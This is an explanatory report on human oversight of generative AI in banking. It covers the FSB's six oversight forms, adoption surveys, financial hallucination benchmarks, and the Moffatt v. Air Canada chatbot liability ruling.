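# Human checks on generative AI in banking and financial services

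## What do banks use language models for, and what does a human check consist of?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or code. In banking it mostly means large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text and which write an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Banks, brokers and insurers use them to answer customers, draft letters and offers, summarise files and prepare compliance paperwork. The models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are outputs that read as plausible but are false, incomplete or unsupported by the source they should be based on.

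A false statement can do real damage in finance, because a customer may borrow or invest based on it and the firm is generally responsible for what it tells people. Firms usually address this by having a person check the model's output. This is often called "a human in the loop", but the phrase covers very different arrangements, from an employee who reads every draft before it goes out to a team leader who looks through a sample once a week. How closely a person needs to check depends on what the model does, who sees its output and what the country's law requires.

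### How a language model answers, and how a scripted chatbot does

Suppose a customer types, "What do you charge if I go overdrawn without arranging it?" The software cuts the message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and places them after whatever standing instructions the bank has written for the model. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

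P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the next token well across its training text, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. In an invented example, a reply has reached "The daily fee is £", and the model gives "5" a probability of 40% and "6" a probability of 25%, with the rest spread over other numbers. Neither the training nor the prediction involves checking the bank's price list. The software often picks the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so two customers who ask the same question can get different fees. Always picking the most probable token would make the answers more consistent but not more accurate.

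A bank can give the model its price list through retrieval, in which a search program fetches passages from approved documents and adds them to the question. This makes the correct fee by far the most likely continuation. But the model still composes the sentence, and it can omit a condition or misstate an exception.

For a scripted chatbot, people at the bank list topics customers ask about, such as overdraft fees, lost cards and changes of address, and write a reply to each in advance. When a customer sends a message, the software uses keywords or a small trained classifier to match it to a topic, then returns the stored reply, perhaps with a balance or date filled in from the customer's account. If nothing matches well, it asks the customer to rephrase or passes the conversation to an employee. The chatbot can pick the wrong reply or an outdated one, but it can't make a statement that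 nobody at the bank wrote.

That difference determines how a bank can check the system. A compliance officer can read all 300 replies of a scripted chatbot before launch, and then only has to reread those that someone edits. Nobody can read in advance everything a language model might write, so the bank has to check outputs one at a time, check a sample of them, or test the system and accept some remaining errors. Alternatively, the bank can use a language model only to work out what the customer wants, and have the software reply with approved text. This removes most of the risk of invented statements, but also most of the flexibility.

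### Front-end and back-end work

Work is front-end if its output reaches the customer and back-end if the output stays inside the bank, regardless of which department runs the tool. Some tools are borderline cases.

Several good examples come from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities. It published a consultation report in June 2026, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), with case studies from unnamed firms. One of them is a global systemically important bank, meaning a bank so large and connected that its failure could damage the world's financial system. Its corporate relationship managers had too little time to prepare for meetings, and some clients went underserved. The bank built an AI platform that combines news feeds and research reports with its own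 internal knowledge bases. The platform helps with two of the front-end tasks that banks talk about most:

- An insight: an up-to-date briefing on a client's situation, which the manager reads before the meeting.
- An offer: a proposal tailored to that client, which the manager takes to the meeting or sends afterwards.

Preparation time fell by about half and client dialogue roughly tripled. The bank expected to give the platform to about 3,500 managers in its 2026 financial year. In both tasks, the model's output goes through a manager before it reaches the client, so the manager can check it. But more dialogue also means more generated text for the same manager to read.

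The clearest example of front-end work is a message to a customer, such as the reply to the overdraft question. The chatbot can send the reply directly, or it can give an employee a draft to correct and send.

As an example of file summarization, the FSB describes a medium-sized regional bank that built an "AI Approver Assistant" for loans to small and medium-sized businesses. The tool extracts data from a borrower's financial documents and writes the credit narrative, which explains whether the borrower can repay. It cut the time needed for a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The tool extracted financial data with just over 80% accuracy, and credit approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material. These results are good for a first draft but poor for a final document, because as many as one in five extracted items could be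 wrong and the approver has to find the errors.

Banks commonly use language models to draft compliance documents in anti-money-laundering work. When an account triggers an alert, an investigator has to establish what happened. Some medium-sized and large institutions told the FSB that they use generative tools to correlate information from several sources and write the investigative narrative, and that this saves a lot of time. The investigator then uses the draft to decide whether the bank should report the customer to the authorities. Customers don't read the narrative, but an error in it can still lead the bank to close an innocent customer's account or leave a criminal's account open.

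The FSB found that banks were progressing rapidly in using AI for back-office operations and risk management. They were more cautious about using it for core financial decisions in the front office, where they worried about explaining how a system reached its result.

### How many firms use it

Official surveys mostly count AI of every kind, including the statistical models that banks have long used for credit scoring and fraud detection. The UK has the longest recent series, run by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 58% of firms used AI in 2022 and 75% in 2024. Foundation models, a class of general-purpose models that includes language models, made up only 17% of the uses firms reported in 2024.

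The fourth round, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) gives the new share of firms using AI as 86%. Firms had until 31 July to respond, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), so the figures describe the summer of 2026. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on the *Financial Times*, adds that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, which carry out steps through other software as well as writing text, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. The sample is small, with about 100 firms completing the whole questionnaire, and the answers are self-reported. "80% have deployed agents" may cover anything from a pilot in one team to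 a system in daily use. The 2% figure is probably more informative, because it suggests that firms are keeping people closely involved when they use the technology.

Hong Kong has older but more detailed data on generative AI in retail banking. In May 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) questioned 28 retail-focused institutions for its *Survey on Consumer Protection in respect of the Use of Big Data*. Eleven of them (39%) were using generative AI or planned to. The most common generative uses were summarisation and translation, with 10 mentions, followed by coding with four. Internal chatbots, drafts of customer replies and sales material had two each. The institutions reported 12 customer chatbots among their AI uses of all kinds, but none among their generative uses, so the chatbots serving customers were apparently of the older, non-generative type. The proportions have very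 likely shifted in the two and a half years since.

In the 2026 UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms class as high-materiality, meaning those that matter most to the business (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, according to 凤凰网. A bank in that position can hardly inspect how the model works, but it can test the model from outside and review its output.

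### Six forms of human oversight

The FSB's June 2026 consultation report lists six common forms of human oversight and leaves each firm to choose among them according to the risk. The final version came out on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it keeps the same 12 voluntary recommended practices, with human oversight as the tenth, and adds material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The definitions below come from the June text. The chatbot in the examples is imaginary and uses a language model to answer a retail bank's customers about fees, cards and loans.

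Human-in-the-loop means that a person approves every decision the AI makes. The FSB recommends it where accuracy matters more than speed, such as in approving a health insurance claim. For the chatbot, the model drafts a reply and an employee checks it against the price list before the customer sees it. This is the strictest form of human check and the most expensive. If 10,000 questions arrive in a day and each takes one minute to check, the checks take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour days. Customers also have to wait for the check, which makes the chatbot much less useful.

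Human approval takes less work when people approve something less frequent than individual outputs. Another bank in the FSB's case studies runs an AI agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect, but not the millions of payments that the rules then screen each day. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* still treats this model as limited, because approving each decision does not scale as firms use more agents.

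Under human-on-the-loop oversight, the system runs by itself and a person steps in periodically or when needed. The FSB gives the example of a chatbot that handles routine inquiries alone. Software alerts an employee when it detects frustration in the customer's messages or when requests exceed what the chatbot can handle. A low confidence score can also trigger the alert. This is cheap and fast, but it can miss hallucinations. A customer who is told the wrong fee in a polite, fluent sentence has no reason to sound frustrated, so no alert goes off. Periodic spot checks of finished conversations catch some of these errors, but only after the customer has read them.

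AI-in-the-loop oversight uses a second AI system to help people monitor the first. In the chatbot's case, a separate program could compare every reply with the price list and send mismatches to an employee, who decides what to do. The FSB expects firms to need this as they use AI for more tasks. It combines easily with the previous form, since its alerts are better than those based on a customer's tone of voice. But the employee sees only what the second system flags, and if the two systems share a weakness, both can miss the same error.

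In human-in-command oversight, managers decide how much the system may do on its own, set its limits and answer for its overall effect. For the chatbot, they might allow explanations of fees, forbid investment recommendations, and require a transfer to an employee whenever a customer mentions debt problems. Nobody reviews individual replies under this arrangement. The FSB has highly autonomous systems in mind here, especially AI agents.

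A kill switch lets a person halt or restrict the system. The FSB includes a step-by-step handover from the machine to people. The bank could shut the chatbot down entirely, or use scripted replies for questions about loans while the model keeps answering questions about branch opening hours. Someone has to notice the problem first, and the switch has no effect on replies customers have already received.

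Contestability lets a customer appeal to a person and obtain redress. The FSB's example is an applicant who suspects bias in an AI-assisted loan refusal. A customer could also appeal if the chatbot told them that no fee applied and they then found one on their statement. An employee would read the stored conversation, compare it with the account terms and refund the fee if the customer was right. This form of check works only for people who discover that the answer was wrong and complain.

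A bank can truthfully report "human oversight" of a chatbot even if no employee reads its replies before they go out. Of the six forms of oversight, only human-in-the-loop requires a person to approve every reply, and that person may still add little. The FSB calls oversight meaningful when the people doing it have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. An employee who approves drafts without access to the price list lacks the ability. One who needs a manager's permission to hold back a reply lacks the authority, and one whose bonus depends on the number of chats closed has an incentive to click "approve". The FSB also warns that a person's involvement does not guarantee effective oversight, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

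### Duty, expectation and choice

The supervisors that come up most often are these:

- The US banking agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which divide the supervision of American banks among them.
- The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms, under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission.
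- The FCA oversees how UK financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets.
- The Bank of England, through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), oversees the financial soundness of UK banks and insurers.
- In the EU, the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks of the euro area, while the European Banking Authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority draft common standards and guidelines.
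- The HKMA supervises banks in Hong Kong.
- Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) licenses and supervises firms that deal in or advise on securities and futures.

At a bank, "the regulator wants a human in the loop" can mean three different things, and a firm that leaves the human out faces quite different consequences in each case.

A human check may be a legal duty, meaning that a statute or binding rule requires a person to check and a firm that skips the check breaks the law or rule. For example, FINRA's rule on communications with the public requires a qualified principal, a senior person registered with FINRA, to approve many of a brokerage firm's retail communications before use.

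More often the speaker means a supervisor's expectation. The supervisor describes what it regards as good practice, asks firms about it and may criticise those that fall short, but departing from it does not in itself break the law. The FSB's list also belongs in this category, though less directly, because the FSB supervises no banks and its decisions are not binding. National authorities also set expectations this way. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from supervisory work and from trials with firms. According to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the Bank of England and the PRA have made AI a supervisory priority for 2026 and intend to pursue it through dialogue with firms.

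A firm may also check outputs when no one requires it to, because it is legally liable for the result. The law leaves it to the firm to decide how to manage that liability. A bank that has to compensate customers for false statements may decide that 21 readers cost less than the complaints. It may instead keep the language model away from customers, or accept a few errors and pay for them.

Suppose a chatbot sends a customer a correct reply that no employee has checked. If the law requires a check, the firm has broken the rule even though the reply was correct. If supervisors only expect a check, the firm has broken no rule, but it may face awkward questions at the next supervisory visit. If the check was the firm's own choice, skipping it has no regulatory consequence.

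Expectations can become stricter over time. The law firm Skadden thinks the FSB's practices are likely to influence supervisors and advises financial institutions to compare their own governance with them (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). In its reply to the consultation, the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, asked authorities not to turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements and to keep the final text proportionate and based on principles (GFMA, 2026). The practices remain voluntary for now, so a bank that wants to know whether a person must read its chatbot's replies has to check the binding rules in its own jurisdiction.

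## How often are language models wrong about money, and why?

How much a human check achieves depends on how often the model is wrong and in what way. In 2025 and 2026 tests of language models in finance, failure rates ranged from under 5% to over 90%, depending on the model and on whether it had to recall a fact, read a long document or handle a customer's request from start to finish.

### Where the errors come from

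The best-known error is guessing a fact that wasn't in the model's training text. A model can describe an account that wasn't in that text as fluently as a famous one. In 2026 Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked five public chatbots for the best savings rates. ChatGPT named a product that didn't exist, Copilot quoted inaccurate rates, and the other three couldn't identify the best rates.

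Other answers are out of date, because a model's training text stops at some point while interest rates, tax rules and allowances keep changing. In the same test, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries shown with Google's search results) quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT referred a person with a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Web search doesn't reliably prevent this, because old pages stay online. A bank can have the same problem on a smaller scale if last year's price list is still in its document store.

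A model can also have the right document and misread it. Suppose a price list sets an overdraft fee of £5 a day but waives it for customers less than £15 overdrawn. A model may still tell a customer who is £10 overdrawn to expect the fee. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) describe a more complicated case from a simulated bank they built, where language models served the customers. One customer wanted the highest possible savings rate. Some documents advertised a bonus rate for savers who also took a particular credit card. Many models recommended that combination, although another account had a base rate worth more than the bonus.

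Banks sell many products with similar names and slightly different terms, so a model can answer a question with facts about the wrong product. A customer of the simulated bank asked which account had the highest referral bonus, without naming a type of account. Many models treated this as a question about credit cards and left out the other referral programmes. Public chatbots also mix up countries. When Which? asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions, ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, whereas British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. In back-end work, a model can mix up people. If a loan file covers a company director and her father, who share a surname, a summary might attribute his missed payments to her.

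Models also tend to accept what customers tell them. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes an earlier Which? test, from September 2025, in which researchers asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an Isa, a British tax-free savings account. The allowance was actually £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. In the simulated bank, a customer whose transaction dispute was still under review claimed that the bank had approved it and asked for the money. Many models credited the account without checking.

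Arithmetic can go wrong because a model without a calculator predicts digits in the same way that it predicts words. Suppose a customer is £1,200 overdrawn for 12 days at an equivalent annual rate of 39.9%. The interest is

1,200 × (1.399^(12/365) − 1) = £13.32

A model may get a digit wrong when calculating the power. It may also use a simpler formula, 1,200 × 0.399 × 12/365, and get £15.74. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is wrong because the equivalent annual rate already includes compound interest.

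An answer can also mislead by omission, even if every sentence in it is true. When Which? asked for investment tips in 2026, several chatbots left out the risks of investing and the usual advice to hold shares for at least five years. In the 2025 test, the tools seldom suggested consulting a registered professional on legal and financial questions. Newer models do not always omit less. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, from November 2026, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) attributes the drop to the model omitting key facts more often.

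Finally, a language model can give different answers to the same question because it picks tokens partly at random. Shi and colleagues ran each task four times and counted how often a model succeeded every time. With one type of document search, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 24.7% of the time on a single attempt, and in all four attempts on 13.4% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded all four times on only about 0.4% of them (0.247⁴). So the model must have solved some tasks fairly reliably and been erratic on others. A bank that tries each test question only once can't tell which ones the model would consistently get right.

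### How often models guess when they do not know

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The current version has 3,000 questions, which the models answer in their own words, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. They cover business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. The page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

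incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Correct answers appear nowhere in this formula. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting, meaning that the models did as much reasoning as they could before answering. It's tempting to read this as "59% of Astra's answers are wrong". What it means is that, of the questions Astra failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and declined or gave a partial answer to the rest. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer is

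hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

where accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. If a model with a hallucination rate of 59% had an accuracy of 70%, it would give wrong answers to 0.59 × 30%, or about 18%, of all questions.

A model can answer more questions correctly than another and still make more false statements. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% in autumn 2026, the highest on the Artificial Analysis page. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, was 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. That is about 69% of the questions it did not answer correctly, a share known as the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and just under 5% wrongly.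 Fable would answer more of a customer's questions correctly, but it would also make almost five times as many false statements. Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower hallucination rate, 4%. When Carbon came out in late October, Google offered it only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so most banks could not just switch to it.

The questions are deliberately hard. When Artificial Analysis introduced the current version of the test in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy. The test measures what a model can recall without consulting a bank's documents. A bank's customers mostly ask easier questions, but they also ask about the bank's own terms, which a model may never have seen in training.

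Models have improved quickly on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported when the test launched in November 2025 that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Both figures come from the older question set, so they can't be compared with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

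OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra are much lower. According to Fortune (2026), the launch announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% about three hours later. It also lowered the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. A bank comparing suppliers could therefore find rates of 2% and 51% for the same model. These figures measure different things, and neither is the error rate the bank's customers would experience.

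### Money questions put to public chatbots

The 2026 Which? test used questions closer to those ordinary people ask. Its researchers gave the free versions of five tools 15 common questions about pensions, debt, investing, saving, insurance, equity release, tax and mortgages. They marked each answer out of 20 for accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility.

| Tool | Accuracy | Ethical responsibility | Overall |
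|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 66% | 60% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 61% | 60% | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 58% | 54% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 58% | 47% | 60% |

These scores allow partial credit, like marks on a school essay. A sound answer with one outdated rate would lose only some marks, so 67% for accuracy does not mean that a third of the answers were false.

The tools did best on questions whose answers were easy to find online, such as how equity release works or how much the state pension is worth. They were also fairly good at asking for missing information. When the researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both salary and deposit, while the two Google tools at first asked only for salary.

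Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. That is a fair point against using the test to rank the tools, but it does much less to explain away individual errors, such as a savings product that doesn't exist. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave different results in its own tests with web search switched on. But as Laughlin points out, tools often have web search switched off by default, so many people may see the kind of answer that Which? saw.

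The 2025 test was larger but less specific to money. Researchers asked six tools 40 questions across four areas, including finance, with a deliberately flawed question in each area. Experts marked all 228 responses. TBC's *AI tools giving risky consumer advice, warns Which?* (2025) gives overall scores of 71% for Perplexity, 64% for ChatGPT and 55% for Meta AI. Perplexity came top in 2025 and joint last in 2026, but the questions differed, so this doesn't show that it got worse.

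Both tests are somewhat old. OpenAI mentioned GPT-5.5 as one of its latest models in its reply to the 2026 test, and has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer models probably guess less, judging by the fall in the hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis measures. That rate doesn't cover missing risk warnings or links to bad sources, so there is less reason to assume progress on those.

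### Long documents and analyst work

A credit analyst or compliance officer is more likely to give a model a long file than a quick question. Surge AI's GDP.pdf tests how well models read such files. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it uses 100 PDFs from ten fields, totaling 4,592 pages, and the evidence a model needs is spread across text, tables, charts, footnotes and exclusions. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, about 13 per document, and a model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion for that task.

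GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of tasks in September 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Neon passed 33.4% in November, in line with the highest scores measured (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Neon passed only 28.0% when set to reason more. Chance alone can move a score by several points in a test of 100 documents, so small differences between models mean little.

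Answers can be mostly right even when only a third of them pass. If a model met each of the 13 criteria independently with a probability of 92%, it would meet all of them about a third of the time, because 0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34. A typical answer may therefore have one or two points missing or wrong. Such answers are useful as drafts but unsafe as final documents, much like the credit narratives of the regional bank in the FSB's case studies.

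Other figures for finance are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *Finance & Accounting Index* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with a score of 59, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57. The index is a weighted average of scores for multi-step office work (30%), business knowledge (25%), reasoning (15%), avoiding hallucinations (15%), using software tools (10%) and handling long documents (5%). A score of 59 can help a bank choose between models, but it doesn't mean that 41% of the model's statements about finance are false. Researchers have also built tests for narrower kinds of financial work, including *FINCOSMOS* (2026), which evaluates agents, and FinAuditing, which has models work across several financial documents.

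### What retrieval fixes

τ-Banking, a test set in a simulated bank, gives the best evidence on retrieval because Shi and colleagues varied which documents the models could see. The bank has 698 documents, which cover product terms and internal procedures for staff. In each of the 97 tasks, the model talks with a customer played by another language model. Completing a task requires an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 operations in the bank's software.

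In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and asks the bank to freeze a card, but the rules for that card require the model to cancel it. In another, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects increases while a dispute is open, so the model has to handle the two requests in the right order.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) explains that a program checks nearly all tasks by comparing the bank's database with the correct final state. The model gets no credit for a nearly correct result. The percentages in the table are single-attempt success rates for models from late 2025.

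| What the model could see | Average of all models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | about 2% | – |
| All 698 documents at once | – | about 12% |
| Keyword search | 17.0% | 24.5% |
| Search by meaning (better of two versions) | 17.1% | 24.7% |
| Documents as files, searched with typed commands | 19.2% | 25.5% |
| Exactly the documents needed | 32.2% | 39.7% |

Without documents, the models scored only 2%, all of it from two tasks that check whether a model avoids inventing an answer when the information is absent. *Learning on the Job* argues that this is typical of real organisations, whose internal rules are not in any model's training data. A bank therefore needs retrieval, which supplies missing facts and, if the documents are current, replaces outdated ones.

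Search was a weak point, though. Success nearly doubled, from about 17% to 32%, when the researchers supplied exactly the right documents. Search quality also depends on the model, because the model writes the search terms. With the same search engine, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the necessary documents and GPT-5.2 without extra reasoning found 28%. Giving the model all the documents at once did not solve the problem, because the irrelevant ones interfered.

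Even when given exactly the right documents, the best model failed on 60% of tasks because it did not use the information properly. Shi and colleagues had language models classify the unsuccessful conversations from all the set-ups. About 23% involved inefficient searching or unjustified assumptions about what the customer meant, and 14.5% involved products whose terms depend on one another. Another 5% came from doing things in the wrong order and 4% from trusting the customer's claims. The simulated customers caused few of the failures. Annotators read 194 conversations and found four in which the customer made an error serious enough to spoil the task.

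Newer models do about twice as well. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, the company's own run of the test, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Artificial Analysis now treats it as a legacy test, so the newest models may be missing, and the conditions may differ from those in the original study. Still, the best listed model fails about half the time on tasks like those of a bank's customer service staff.

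This doesn't mean that half of the model's statements are false, because a model can describe every product correctly and still fail by skipping one of the ten operations. A question about the overdraft fee, which one document answers, is also far easier than a task that requires 18 documents.

### Citations, calculators and permission to decline

An answer with citations is easier to check but can still be wrong. In their replies to Which?, OpenAI and Microsoft both pointed to the links in their tools' answers. But some of the sources that AI tools cited were poor. ChatGPT cited a Reddit thread on council tax reductions, and Google's AI Overviews cited an American enthusiast's YouTube video on investing and an Instagram clip on Isas.

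A bank can avoid such sources by allowing only approved documents, but a genuine citation may still not support the sentence it is attached to. A customer who sees a link to the official price list may trust the answer more and never open the link. Citations also don't reveal omissions, because a condition the model left out has no link beside it.

A calculator, or a short program that the model writes and runs, removes slips in the arithmetic. It doesn't check whether the model chose the right formula or took the right figures from the file. In the overdraft example, a calculator given the wrong formula would return £15.74 instead of £13.32. A bank can prevent this formula error by having its existing software compute the interest and the model only pass on the result. The model must still request the calculation for the right account and dates.

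Permission to decline works against guessing. Suppose a correct answer is worth G to the bank, a wrong one costs it L, and declining is worth nothing either way. If the model is right with probability p, answering pays only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (G + L)

Artificial Analysis' net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If a false statement about a loan costs the bank nine times what a correct one is worth, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

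The model has to estimate p, and it can be confident and wrong. If it has misread a footnote or mistaken one account for another, that error won't lead it to decline. Declining also makes work for staff, because in a bank many of the questions a model declines would go to an employee. By the calculation above, Gemini 4 Carbon declined or only partly answered about 37% of the AA-Omniscience questions, against about 10% for Claude Fable 5.1.

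A clarifying question is often better than a guess or a refusal. The customer who asked about referral bonuses should have been asked which type of account they meant.

### What is known about banks' own chatbots

A bank chatbot that uses only approved documents should avoid several of the errors Which? found. It doesn't draw on Reddit, it can assume that the customer lives in Britain, and employees can delete outdated price lists. But it can still find the wrong document, misread the right one, confuse two accounts or leave out a condition.

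There is little evidence on how often this happens in practice. None of the tests described here examined a bank's live chatbot. Which? tested public tools, and τ-Banking uses an invented bank with invented documents and customers. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that real customers vary more in expertise and use more colloquial, ungrammatical or ambiguous language, which probably makes real conversations harder. But most real questions are much simpler than the tasks in the test. The τ-Banking failure rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for a real bank, where the rate could be higher or lower.

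To find out how often its model is wrong, a bank needs to measure the residual error rate, the share of outputs that are still wrong after all checks, on its own customers' questions. It should count wrong loan terms separately from wrong branch opening hours. Small tests are of little use for this. If a chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day and gets 1% wrong, it gives customers 100 wrong answers a day. A test of 97 randomly chosen questions, the number of tasks in τ-Banking, would find no errors about 38% of the time (0.99⁹⁷ ≈ 0.38).

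## Who answers for what a bank's chatbot says?

The bank is usually responsible for what its chatbot says. If a chatbot on a bank's website quotes the wrong fee, the law generally treats the answer as the bank's own statement, just like its price list. A bank therefore has a reason to check its model's output even where no rule mentions AI. How strong that reason is depends on who can make the bank pay for an error and how likely they are to try.

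### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is an airline case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, according to Lerners' *It Was My Chatbot Not Me*.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could get the reduced rate if they submitted a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out requests made after the trip. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380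 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned applying after the trip. Moffatt bought a ticket for $794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for $845.38.

Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link to the correct page. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

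Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

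Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- **Duty of care.** The airline owed one because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- **An untrue or misleading statement.** The chatbot's reply contradicted the policy.
- **Negligence.** Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It did not explain why customers should trust the other page more, or why they should have to check one part of the website against another.
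- **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong.
- **Loss.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Rivers worked out what the two tickets would have cost at the reduced fare, with taxes and charges, and awarded the difference, $650.88. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. The decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, so by its own figures the damages should have been $670.88.

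### How far the ruling applies to banks

The decision has little formal weight. Small-claims rulings do not bind other courts, and the airline, represented by an employee, submitted very little evidence. In a message to other academic lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law, which already made companies liable for their pre-programmed tools. That is probably the best reason to expect the same result for a bank. Like the airline, a bank serves consumers, and they have at least as much reason to rely on its answers.

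It is harder to say what counts as reasonable care by a bank. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that it is not clear that Air Canada's chatbot used AI at all. Given the date, it was probably scripted, so an employee could have caught the false reply by reading it before launch. A bank using a language model might instead have to show that it had tested the model on thousands of questions, restricted it to approved documents and had employees read a sample of conversations. A court would then have to decide whether those checks were enough, given that language models are known to make things up.

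Most wrong answers would never reach a court. A customer who pays an unexpected £5 overdraft fee is unlikely to sue, and one who would have gone overdrawn whatever the chatbot said has lost nothing because of its answer. A bank that gives 100 wrong answers a day might therefore face hardly any claims. Financial regulation matters more than lawsuits here, because regulators can act on many small losses at once.

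### Financial rules on wrong and evasive answers

In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 bans unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices. The main federal agency for enforcing it is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets for this purpose. The three words have separate tests:

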